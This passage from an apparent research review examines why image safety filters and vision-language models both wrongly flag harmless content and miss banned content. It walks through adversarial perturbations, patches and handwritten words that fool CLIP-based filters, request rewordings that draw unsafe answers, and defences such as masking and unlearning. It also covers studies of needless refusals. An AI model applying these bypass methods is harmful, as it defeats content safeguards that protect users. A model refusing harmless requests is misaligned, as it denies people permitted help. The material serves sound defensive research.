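This matters for filters built on CLIP, but it doesn't show that geometry is the cause. If noise needs only a slight adjustment to match a description, the adjusted examples will keep nearly all the variety of the original noise. The large number of dimensions may therefore follow partly from small changes being enough. A network that relies on thousands of faint patterns could also produce examples that vary in as many dimensions, in which case the geometric account and that of Ilyas and colleagues would describe the same weakness.

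A shortage of training data could also be a cause. Training pictures cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, so a network may draw its boundary almost arbitrarily elsewhere. This would explain the adversarial bugs, which differ between copies trained on the same data, but not the relabelling experiment, because patterns that appeared by chance in one training set wouldn't help a network classify new photographs.

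### Too many concepts in too little space

Research from 2025 traces the weakness to how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal values. If it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, because an ordinary picture activates only a few concepts at a time.

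A perturbation can activate many concepts at once. Suppose 200 unrelated concepts each overlap with the direction for nudity by 0.05. If the perturbation shifts each concept by 0.1, in whichever way lowers the reading for nudity, that reading falls by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The same linear argument applies to concepts inside the network as to pixels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small artificial networks whose overlap could be controlled. When a network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, the most damaging perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. The account also explains why perturbations made for one network can fool another. Between 5% and 98% of them did so, depending on how strongly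 the training data constrained the arrangement of the concepts.

The evidence from real pictures is weaker. When the researchers compressed CIFAR-10's ten categories into two dimensions, the overlaps between categories predicted the effects of perturbations with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. The correlation rose again when weight decay, a common training setting, made the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause adversarial examples but isn't the only possible cause.

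*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the paper's artificial networks, more superposition generally made them easier to fool, and training them against adversarial examples reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence there is indirect.

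They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They argue that the perturbations contain overlapping traces of useful features, which a new network can learn from. If so, the experiment doesn't prove that the original network relied on meaningless patterns. The network may have learned sensible features but stored them too close together.

An NSFW classifier may have only two categories, so its final layer needs little superposition. But a CLIP embedding has to represent a huge number of concepts in several hundred numbers. If overlaps between those concepts' representations cause most of the misses, a filter could stop flagging women's faces and sausages and still be just as easy to bypass.

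The relabelling experiment could be adapted to test whether the two errors are linked. Researchers would perturb harmless pictures until a nudity filter flagged them, then train a second network to tell them apart from harmless pictures the filter still passed. The two groups would differ only in the perturbations. If the second network flagged the same ordinary pictures of women as the original filter, whatever the perturbations exploit would also contribute to the false positives. If it recognised pornography but passed those pictures, the two errors would probably have different causes.

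## Patches and written words that override the rest of the picture

An attacker usually has to compute an imperceptible perturbation for a specific picture, but visible changes can be simpler. The same sticker can work on many pictures, and a handwritten word is sometimes enough to mislead a model built on CLIP.

An adversarial patch is a visible region designed to dominate a classifier's output wherever it appears in a picture. Unlike an imperceptible perturbation, which can change every pixel but only slightly, a patch can completely change the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

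*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a printed sticker meant to make object classifiers report a toaster. VGG16, a convolutional network, recognised a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

The researchers had optimised the patch over many photographs, so it didn't depend on a particular background. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted in the same way, worked much less well. The patch also had some effect on an image recognition app that the researchers had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

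### How a small region can outvote the rest

Suppose a filter divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, gives each of the 49 squares a score for explicit content, and flags the picture if the average is above 0. In an explicit photograph, 45 squares score 2. A patch covers the other four and makes each of them score −30. The average is then

(45 × 2 − 4 × 30) / 49 ≈ −0.6

and the photograph passes, even though 45 squares still look explicit to the filter. With all the signs reversed, a harmless picture gets flagged. Averaging makes no allowance for how implausible a score of −30 is next to so many scores of 2.

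*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in ResNet-50. On a ten-category version of ImageNet, the network misclassified 99.1% of pictures when a patch covered 3% of each one. Yet only 56.4% of its local predictions, the answers it would give from single squares of its final grid, were wrong. The patch changed the network's overall answer because it produced extremely large values, which dominated the average. It also affected squares it didn't cover, because each square in the final grid draws on a region up to 483 pixels wide.

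Adding up local evidence works well on ordinary pictures, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn anything else. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that classifies 33-by-33-pixel pieces of a picture separately and averages the results. Its top five predictions included the right category for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. For a network like this, five loose wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The paper's network classified a miniskirt as a book jacket because of the prominent lettering in the picture.

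VGG16 also combined distant parts of a picture mostly by adding up their effects. In deeper networks, the relationships between the parts mattered more, so the averaging example best describes older networks.

Brown and colleagues suggest that patches also work because ImageNet classifiers have to give each picture a single label. The classifiers therefore learn to pick out the most prominent item, and a patch can be more prominent than any real object. A nudity filter doesn't have to choose one item, because a picture of a nude next to a toaster still contains nudity. It could flag a picture whenever any one square scores high. That rule would catch the patched photograph in the example, but a single misleading square would be enough to flag a harmless picture.

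### When a label replaces the object

CLIP can make a similar mistake with ordinary handwriting. The Decoder reported that the model identified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note that read "iPod".

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) explained such errors in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by looking at CLIP's neurons, the units that compute its internal values. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the comic book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and "$$$". Responding to both a thing and its name helps CLIP match pictures with captions, because the two often belong with the same caption. But the neuron's value alone doesn't show whether the picture contains the thing or just the word.

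The researchers then added short texts to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. When the text was "trash", the model labeled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. It labeled 62.2% as great white sharks when the text was "shark", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". These labels came from a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, and LAION's filter is built in much the same way. Training a new classifier on top of CLIP therefore doesn't necessarily remove the weakness.

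This kind of change requires no computation or access to the model's internals. OpenAI pointed out that it takes only pen and paper.

### Whether newer models still trust the label

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. They gave 1,162 of these photographs to 99 CLIP-type models and a smaller number of vision-language models, and each model had to choose between the object and the written word. For comparison, they covered the writing with the note's colour. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

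| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The 99 CLIP-type models lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy. The test was harsh because the misleading written word was always one of only two possible answers. The OpenAI model in the table chose that word about 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

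Models with the same design scored from 68% to 92% with the writing visible, depending on which pictures they were trained on. The language model seems to matter too. All the LLaVA models use a CLIP image encoder from OpenAI that scored only 33.9% by itself, yet the largest LLaVA scored 84.9%. Size doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since the much larger Llama model did worse.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested whether the look or the meaning of words in a picture misleads vision-language models. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, answered 88.9% of questions correctly on the original pictures and 57.1% when misleading words were added. Changing how the words looked, for example by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Replacing, garbling or deleting the words raised it to 86.6%.

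The models therefore recognised what the words meant and gave them too much weight, rather than just reacting to lettering as a visual pattern. Words irrelevant to the question also had much less influence. If the same is true of nudity filters, "iPod" should have little effect on them, and words related to nudity should have more.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, since GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points. But many filters still use CLIP, which remains vulnerable to patches as well as words. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), CLIP recognised people in infrared pictures with more than 96% confidence, but a patch made it label some of them as zebras or giraffes.

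### What researchers have tested on safety filters

All the error rates above come from models that name objects or answer questions about pictures. These rates show that components of safety filters have this weakness, but they don't measure how often the filters themselves fail.

*Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) describes a patch designed to get explicit pictures past the safety filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion. The filter works only from a picture's CLIP embedding, so if a patch dominates the embedding, the filter has no other information about the rest of the picture.

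There is also evidence that a local cue can make a filter flag a harmless picture. The bra that Mauro held beside him changed how Microsoft's service classified the whole scene, as a patch would, though nobody had designed it to fool the service. The sausages and doughnuts that Stable Diffusion's filter flagged may have had the same effect.

Written words might also override the rest of the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP has a neuron that responds to both hate speech and sexual content. A harmless poster with the word "nude" on it could therefore score too high in Stable Diffusion's filter, which has that word among its banned concepts. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

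The best measurements of attacks that make harmless pictures look banned involve invisible changes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models, which check a user's picture and text before a chatbot receives them. With full access to the models, the researchers altered harmless pictures so that their embeddings resembled those of many unsafe pictures. The guard models flagged 78% to 84% of the altered pictures, even though the researchers didn't know in advance what text would accompany them. Strong evidence of danger in the picture could thus outweigh harmless text, much as a patch outweighs the rest of a picture.

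Patches don't quite fit the third premise, because a patch can work without removing any of a banned picture's surface features. It leaves everything outside its own area unchanged and adds evidence for a different answer. The premise therefore has to include banned pictures that get through by gaining features the filter associates with harmless ones. A written label can be such a feature. For example, the word "iPod" often appears on or near iPods, but adding it to an apple doesn't change what the object is.

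### Defences that hide part of the picture

PatchGuard limits each local prediction to a small area, so a patch can affect only a few of them. It then excludes unusually large values from the total. In the 49-square example, removing the four scores of −30 would bring the average back to 2. A patch with less extreme values might escape detection, but it would have less influence on the verdict.

PatchCleanser, a later method, covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the classifier's answers. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. For 62.1% of the pictures, it guaranteed the right answer against any added square patch covering up to 2% of the pixels.

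*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) improved on PatchCleanser's guaranteed accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points and needed fewer runs of the classifier. The method assumes a known patch size and arranges the masks so that a fixed number of them completely hide any possible patch. For example, if 4 of 36 masked copies of a picture hide the patch, the classifier labels those 4 correctly and gives the other 32 the label that the patch was designed to produce. CertMask detects this split and uses the label from the 4 copies.

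CertMask could make a nudity filter miss an explicit picture. If the only explicit detail is as small as a patch, the 4 copies that hide it look harmless and the other 32 look explicit. CertMask would again use the result from those 4 and let the picture through. This problem is less likely with the object classifiers the researchers tested, because an object usually fills enough of the picture to remain recognisable behind a small mask.

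*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that written words influence CLIP mostly through a small share of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a picture. Switching off at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on ImageNet pictures with misleading words written on them, and lowered it by less than 1 point on ordinary pictures.

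Other defences have had mixed results. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combined two of them and raised accuracy from 54% to 88% on one set of mislabelled pictures, but only from 63% to 67% on another.

Unlike these methods, the one Lu and colleagues propose does not need access to a model's internals. It makes two copies of the picture, replaces the influential words in each copy with a different set of irrelevant words, and accepts the model's new answer if it is the same for both. Across four vision-language models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading words and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong.

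A safety filter, however, may need to block a picture because of the words in it. If someone writes a slur across a harmless photograph, both edited copies would look safe, and the method would accept the wrong answer. Some filters already have this gap. *KidsNanny* (2026) quotes the developers of Google's ShieldGemma 2, who say that pictures made unsafe by the text inside them are outside their detector's scope.

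Words can also show that a picture is allowed, as they did in the Brazilian breast cancer post. A filter that ignored all writing would miss such clues, but one that always trusted writing could pass pornography with a medical label. To avoid both mistakes, a filter has to check whether the words fit the rest of the picture.

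## Evidence that one cue can cause both errors

The fourth premise needs evidence that a single cue affects both errors in the same filter. Two good candidates are photographic style and the opening words of requests to chatbots. Researchers have tested photographic style on image filters, but only for one error at a time. They have tested opening words on chatbots for both errors.

### Photographs and paintings

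Qu and colleagues found that several filters did worse on generated pictures than on pictures from the web. On sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 to 0.727, and that of LAION's classifier from 0.783 to 0.678. MultiHeaded, whose developers trained it only on generated pictures, scored higher on generated pictures (0.815) than on web pictures (0.692). Many of the generated pictures that filters missed showed nudity in an artistic style or combined several small images in a grid.

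To test both features, the researchers chose 40 photographs, half sexual and half violent, that the filters had correctly flagged. They used an image generator to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and made three grid versions with 4, 9 and 16 cells. After they removed pictures whose content had changed, 17 originals and their 153 versions remained, nine for each original. NudeNet and LAION's classifier judged the sexual pictures, and Q16 judged the violent ones. The filters generally flagged fewer pictures as the painted style grew stronger and the number of grid cells increased.

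Factors other than style could also explain the drop in accuracy. The filters had flagged every original correctly, so any redrawing that shifted their scores at random would have lowered their accuracy. Redrawing each photograph as a slightly different photograph would have shown how much of the drop came from style. The grids also shrink details. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of the finest grid is only 56 pixels wide, so a filter may fail to make out the cell's contents. There were also only 17 originals, and if about half were violent, a single photograph would change Q16's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

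The false positives on art suggest the same cue, a photographic look. In tests by Riccio and colleagues, NudeNet flagged censored contemporary works, most of them photographic or photorealistic, more than four times as often as nudes from WikiArt. A filter that treats a photographic look as a sign of explicit content will tend to flag an artist's nude photograph and pass an explicit picture that looks painted.

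But this conclusion combines two studies that each measured only one error. NudeNet is the only filter in both, and the studies may have used different versions of it. Qu and colleagues describe an Xception-type network, while Riccio and colleagues describe a ResNet-50. Also, platforms had already removed every work in one of the art collections, so the collections differ in more than realism.

Another result from Riccio and colleagues comes closer to linking the two errors. The classifier they built from CLIP missed about 17% of the pornography. None of the missed pictures showed sexual intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting, so looking like art may have lowered the pictures' scores. However, the researchers judged this resemblance by eye and didn't report whether the art that the classifier flagged lacked the same qualities.

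Whether style counts as a surface feature also depends on the rule. Qu and colleagues' rule bans explicit content in any medium, so style is irrelevant to it. Under a rule that exempts art, a painted look is a reasonable but unreliable sign that the exemption applies. A filter that relies on it will wrongly block art photography and may pass pornography made to look like a painting.

### Opening words that trigger refusals

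The evidence is stronger for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. Developers train these models to refuse unsafe requests, but the models make errors similar to a filter's, refusing some harmless requests and answering some unsafe ones. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) traced both errors to the words at the start of the request.

The models studied were trained on VLGuard, a collection of pictures and requests in which unsafe requests are paired with refusals and safe requests with ordinary replies. One common question word opened more than 80% of the safe requests, while another opening word appeared only in unsafe ones. Neither word makes a request safe or unsafe, but a model that answers requests opening with the common word and refuses those opening with the other will get many training examples right without considering what the user wants.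 The cue is also easy to learn because it always comes at the start of the request.

Chen and colleagues then reworded requests so that they began with the other word but asked for much the same thing. After training on VLGuard, a version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters refused 4.48% of harmless requests in their original wording and 91.76% after rewording. It gave unsafe answers to 0.23% of unsafe requests in their original wording, but when the researchers tried three rewordings of each, it gave at least one unsafe answer for 54.98% of them.

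Several checks suggest that the model had learned this from the training data:

- Before the training, the model refused 0.36% of the harmless requests in either wording.
- Rewording unsafe requests without the key word had little effect on the trained model.
- Hiding the word that encouraged answers made the trained model more likely to refuse, and hiding the other word made it less likely to.
- In a model trained on a different collection, the word that had encouraged answers had the opposite effect. It raised refusals of harmless requests from about 39% to about 79%.

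The last result is especially useful, because the word's meaning was the same in both cases and only the training data had changed.

Rewording may explain a small part of the rise in unsafe answers. A single rewording raised unsafe answers by about 24 percentage points in the trained model, but also by about 10 points in the model without that training. The two errors also came from different words, though both involve the model's reliance on how a request begins.

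### Removing the cue with unlearning

Chen and colleagues' remedy was machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Like refusal training, it adjusts the model to minimise

loss on unsafe requests + γ × loss on ordinary requests

where γ sets the balance between the two. In refusal training, the first loss is small when the model gives the prescribed refusal. In RMU, one of the two unlearning methods they tried, it is

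‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where x is an unsafe request together with a harmful answer, M(x) is the set of values that x produces inside the model, v is a random direction and c sets its length. The model therefore learns to turn unsafe content into meaningless internal values. The other method, NPO, trains the model to move away from its earlier responses to unsafe requests. Neither method gives the model refusals to imitate, so it has less reason to connect an opening word with refusing.

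The table compares the methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentages.

| Training | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| NPO unlearning | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

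Chen and colleagues report that unlearning reduced successful attacks by up to 60.27% and needless refusals by over 84.20%. Both figures are percentage-point differences between refusal training and RMU on reworded requests. The first comes from a larger model, where unsafe answers fell from 69.23% to 8.96%, and the second from the refusals in the last column of the table.

Chen and colleagues changed how they trained the same model, and both errors fell on reworded requests. Simply making the model less inclined to refuse would have reduced one error and increased the other. This experiment is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation would be. If a survey found that the filters with the most false positives were also the easiest to bypass, poor training data or a small network could explain that even if no cue contributed to both errors.

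However, unlearning changes much more than the model's response to opening words. The refusal-trained model refused 99.8% of unsafe requests in their original wording. The RMU model refused only 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94%, so it had become safer mostly by failing to reply sensibly.

This also makes the fall in needless refusals harder to interpret. The measure seems to count only explicit refusals, so an irrelevant answer to a harmless request would not count as an error. The RMU model scored within two percentage points of the original model on four ordinary question-answering tests, so it could still answer most questions as well as before. But those tests didn't include the reworded requests.

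On requests in their original wording, needless refusals fell from 4.48% to 1.25%, but unsafe answers rose from 0.23% to 1.29%. On a second set of requests, refusals fell from 68.68% to 18.11%, while unsafe answers rose from 14.34% to 17.73%. Unlearning with only a tenth of the unsafe examples reduced refusals of reworded harmless requests further, to 1.97%, but raised unsafe answers to reworded requests to 22.12%.

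Reliance on opening words therefore explains both errors on requests that the researchers reworded to expose that reliance. This doesn't show that it explains much of both errors in ordinary use, which the fourth premise requires.

The cue was also in the text, and adding noise to the pictures, blurring them or recolouring them changed the refusal-trained model's error rates by at most about one percentage point. The experiment shows that safety training can teach a model a cue that causes both errors, but it doesn't show that image filters have learned one.

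### Shared cues and shifted thresholds

Some irrelevant cues work like a change of threshold. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture to requests without changing the text. On a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the picture raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral requests, refusals rose from 1% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by no more than two percentage points for the other three models. On harmful requests, the blank picture reduced successful attacks by 5 to 18 percentage points.

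Attaching the picture to every request thus increased one error and reduced the other. But the same cue could increase both errors if harmless requests usually came with a picture and harmful ones didn't. The toy filter fails in the same way, on harmless pictures that have the cue and banned ones that lack it. Researchers therefore have to measure both how often such mismatches occur and how strongly the filter responds to the cue.

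Removing a cue from a filter can also fix one error but worsen the other. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that check a chatbot's written answers. In one training dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "harmless". Guards trained on such data tended to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the answer was harmful.

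Feng and colleagues found and switched off the parts of each network that carried this association. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, so the change was much more selective than unlearning. Before it, an average of 16.39% of all harmful answers across seven guards went from caught to missed when refusal language was added. Afterward, that figure fell to 3.44%. The guards' average F1 score on unaltered answers hardly changed, going from 75.3% to 75.0%.

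The guards now caught 76.7% of the unaltered harmful answers, up from 71.6%, so precision must have fallen for F1 to stay stable. The published figures imply that it fell from about 80% to about 74% on average, which means the guards flagged more harmless answers than before. This makes sense because the cue had lowered harmfulness scores, so weakening it raised them. Refusal language was a real shortcut and caused many misses, but weakening its effect did not reduce false positives.

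### What a decisive experiment would look like

An experiment on an image filter would have to change only the cue and separate the effect of weakening it from the effect of changing the filter's threshold. Photographic style would be a good cue to test. The rule should ban explicit content in any medium, so that changing the style never changes whether an image should be blocked.

Researchers would start with harmless and explicit pictures, some photographic and some painted, and convert each one to the other style. People would check that the content had stayed the same. The researchers would also edit some photographs slightly while keeping them photographic, to measure the effect of the editing itself. They would then run every version through the same filter.

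The next step would be to train two copies of that filter that differ only in their training pictures. For the first copy, most explicit pictures would be photographs and most harmless ones would be paintings. For the second, both groups would contain equal shares of photographs and paintings, so the filter could learn nothing useful from style alone.

The table uses invented error rates, in percentages, to show how the result would differ from that of a higher threshold.

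| Error | First copy | First copy, higher threshold | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless photographs flagged | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless paintings flagged | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Explicit photographs missed | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Explicit paintings missed | 30 | 45 | 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of false positive and increases both kinds of miss. Removing the cue makes the filter treat the two styles alike. If half of the pictures in each group are photographs, removing the cue lowers the overall false positive rate from 12% to 8% and the miss rate from 17.5% to 10%.

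The benefit depends on that mix. If 95% of the pictures are photographs, the false positive rate falls from about 19% to 8%, but the miss rate rises from about 6% to 10%. The cue would be the same with either mix, but it would look like a shared cause of both errors only with the first. To find out whether style explains much of both errors, researchers would therefore also need samples of a platform's real false positives and of the altered pictures that got past its filter. They could then count how many of each the second copy classified correctly.

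Finally, they should test both copies with perturbations too small to see. If the second copy made fewer mistakes on redrawn pictures but these perturbations still reversed nearly all its decisions, style would explain only some of the bypasses.

### Partial versions of the experiment

No published study seems to have done all of this with an image safety filter, but researchers have done most of the parts separately. *Spawrious* (2023) tests classifiers on pictures that reverse the link between background and category found in the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for ones that showed only the misleading cue. They also made classifiers rely less on such cues without retraining them.

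*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes test examples in which people replaced either the picture or the text of a hateful meme, changing as little as possible, so that it was no longer hateful. *Labels or Input?* (2025) added 2,479 memes that pair the original picture with a neutral caption, to discourage models from judging a meme by its picture alone.

One study did remove a cue, though from detectors of AI-generated pictures. *Stay-Positive* (2025) found that two such detectors treated a common compression format as a sign that a picture was real. The researchers retrained them to ignore evidence that a picture was real and use only evidence that it was generated. The detectors became much less sensitive to compression and could still tell real and generated pictures apart. This method doesn't require researchers to know the cue in advance, which would be useful for nudity filters.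 A filter that ignored signs of harmlessness would be harder to bypass by adding them, but it could still flag harmless pictures that resemble nudity, such as a picture of a sausage.

The closest test of safety filters is *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025), which reverses the design described above: it changes the content and keeps the surface features. The researchers used editing software to remove the unsafe element from pictures while changing the rest as little as possible. Automatic checks rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of those that remained, leaving 1,510 pairs.

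Eight vision-language models classified the pictures under a written policy, and none exceeded 76% accuracy. Their most common mistake was to label both pictures in a pair safe, and the next most common was to label both unsafe. A model that relied on surface features would make both mistakes, since the two pictures share most of those features. But a model could also give both pictures the same label because it missed a small detail or its threshold was badly placed. A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation, since the four models tested across a range of thresholds generally separated these pictures less well than ordinary ones.

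Some of the results are also evidence against heavy reliance on surface features. The published precision figures imply that each model flagged between 22 and 36 edited safe versions for every 100 unsafe pictures it flagged. So when a model flagged the unsafe picture in a pair, it passed the safe one at least 64% of the time. These models missed many unsafe pictures, but when they flagged one, they were usually responding to something the edit removed.

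Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs to train small classifiers on embeddings from CLIP and three other models, with 2 to 32 examples of each class. Adding the edited safe pictures gave better results on new, unedited pictures than training on ordinary examples alone. Both F1 and AUC rose. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe picture scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so the classifiers had become better at ranking unsafe pictures above safe ones.

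This is what the shared-cause claim predicts if the edited pictures taught the classifiers to ignore features that safe and unsafe pictures share. But the researchers didn't report misses and false positives separately for these classifiers, or test them on unsafe pictures that had lost their usual surface features. Both could be done with the same classifiers.

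## Whether reducing one error reduces the other

If false positives and easy bypasses have a single cause, removing it should reduce both. Unlearning reduced both in a chatbot, at least on reworded requests. In image classifiers, the best-known defence against faint perturbations often does not reduce both, and it can make a network rely more on backgrounds and other surface features.

### Two opposite faults

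The same filter can be both too sensitive and too invariant. It is too sensitive if its verdict changes when the picture's meaning does not, for example if a faint perturbation gets an explicit photograph past it. It is too invariant if its verdict stays the same when the meaning changes, for example if it still flags a photograph after someone has edited out the only explicit part.

Either fault can produce either error:

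| | Banned picture gets through | Permitted picture gets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | A faint perturbation lowers the score of an explicit photograph | A faint perturbation raises the score of a beach photograph |
| Too invariant | Someone adds a small explicit detail to a harmless photograph, and the score stays low | Someone removes the explicit part of a photograph, and the score stays high |

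In practice, the filter flags unaltered breast examination pictures because it gives medical pictures and pornography the same verdict. This is excessive invariance, a failure to respond to a difference that matters. Invisible bypasses come instead from excessive sensitivity, where changes too small for people to see alter the verdict.

CLIP shows signs of excessive invariance. Helbling and colleagues found that the two pictures in their edited pairs, one unsafe and one safe, had more similar CLIP embeddings than the closest safe and unsafe pictures in an ordinary collection. LLaVA 1.5, which uses the same encoder, made more mistakes on pairs with more similar embeddings. Some similarity is unavoidable, because the edits leave most of the picture unchanged. But a filter that uses only the embedding will struggle to separate two pictures whose embeddings are nearly identical.

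### One shortcut can cause both

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied what classifiers ignore. An ordinary network discards information as it processes a picture, so they built one that can also run backwards to recover the picture. It turns a picture into a long list of numbers and classifies it using only 1,000 of them, one score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

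The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They could make a picture of almost anything receive any classification this way. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, and an approximate version of the method also worked on an ordinary ResNet. However, the changes to the picture could be any size, so the experiment doesn't show that a network's scores would stay the same after a small edit.

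Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective. The information that a picture x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

Here s is the scores and n is the ignored numbers. Training increases the first part. Once a few features predict the label well, the network gains nothing by using the others, so useful information can stay in n.

They tested this on handwritten digits with an added cue. In one version, the position of a single extra pixel identified the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The networks misclassified fewer than 1% of pictures with the cue. When the researchers removed the pixel or shuffled the textures, the error rates rose steeply.

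| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual objective | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, usual objective | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Removing the pixel leaves the digit unchanged, so the ResNet was too sensitive to the pixel. It was also too invariant to the digit's shape, because relying on the pixel made learning the shape largely unnecessary. This shortcut caused both errors, which is consistent with the shared-cause claim.

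The new objective penalises the network for leaving information about the label in the ignored numbers. It cut errors by 22 percentage points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test. The paper's headline improvement, about 38 points, is larger because it is measured against the ResNet. The improved network still got a third of the digits wrong without the pixel.

### Why curing one fault can worsen the other

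The digit networks had an obvious shortcut to remove. Defences against adversarial examples usually work differently, by training a network to keep its verdict whenever a change is small. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that this can't cure both faults:

1. Choose a way to measure the size of a change, such as the largest change to any pixel.
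2. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different meaning.
3. Pixel measurements don't match human judgement, so some changes larger than ε* leave the meaning alone. Shifting the whole picture slightly can be one of them.
4. Train the network to keep its verdict under every change up to a size ε.
5. If ε is no larger than ε*, the network may still change its verdict when the picture shifts. It is too sensitive.
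6. If ε is larger than ε*, the network keeps its verdict even when the meaning changes. It is too invariant.

A measure that always matched human judgement would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as classifying every picture correctly.

The most common defence of this kind is adversarial training. At each step, the training program computes the perturbation within the limit ε that increases the network's loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures, while keeping the original labels. In symbols, it minimises the average of

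max loss(x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ no larger than ε

Tramèr and colleagues tested several defended networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which researchers had made networks robust to large perturbations. They altered 100 digits automatically and others by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit with as small a change as possible. Forty people then said which digits they saw.

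The table gives the percentage of correct answers when no pixel changes by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle column, the changes were computed to fool the network, and the correct answer is the original digit. In the last column, the changes made people see a new digit, and the correct answer is that new digit.

| Network | Perturbed to fool the network | Changed into another digit |
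|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 |
| ABS defence | 8 | 14 |
| Binary-ABS defence | 77 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 92 | 0 |

The networks that best resisted perturbations never detected that the digit had changed. The last column is based on few pictures, since only 21 of the 100 automatic changes at this size led at least 70% of people to agree on a new digit. But the pattern was similar with other kinds of change, and it grew stronger as the researchers raised the limit used in training. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that such defences make networks more vulnerable to changes of meaning. Jacobsen worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

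A mathematical guarantee that a classifier will keep an image's original label doesn't help if people would label the altered image differently. One defence came with a proof that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

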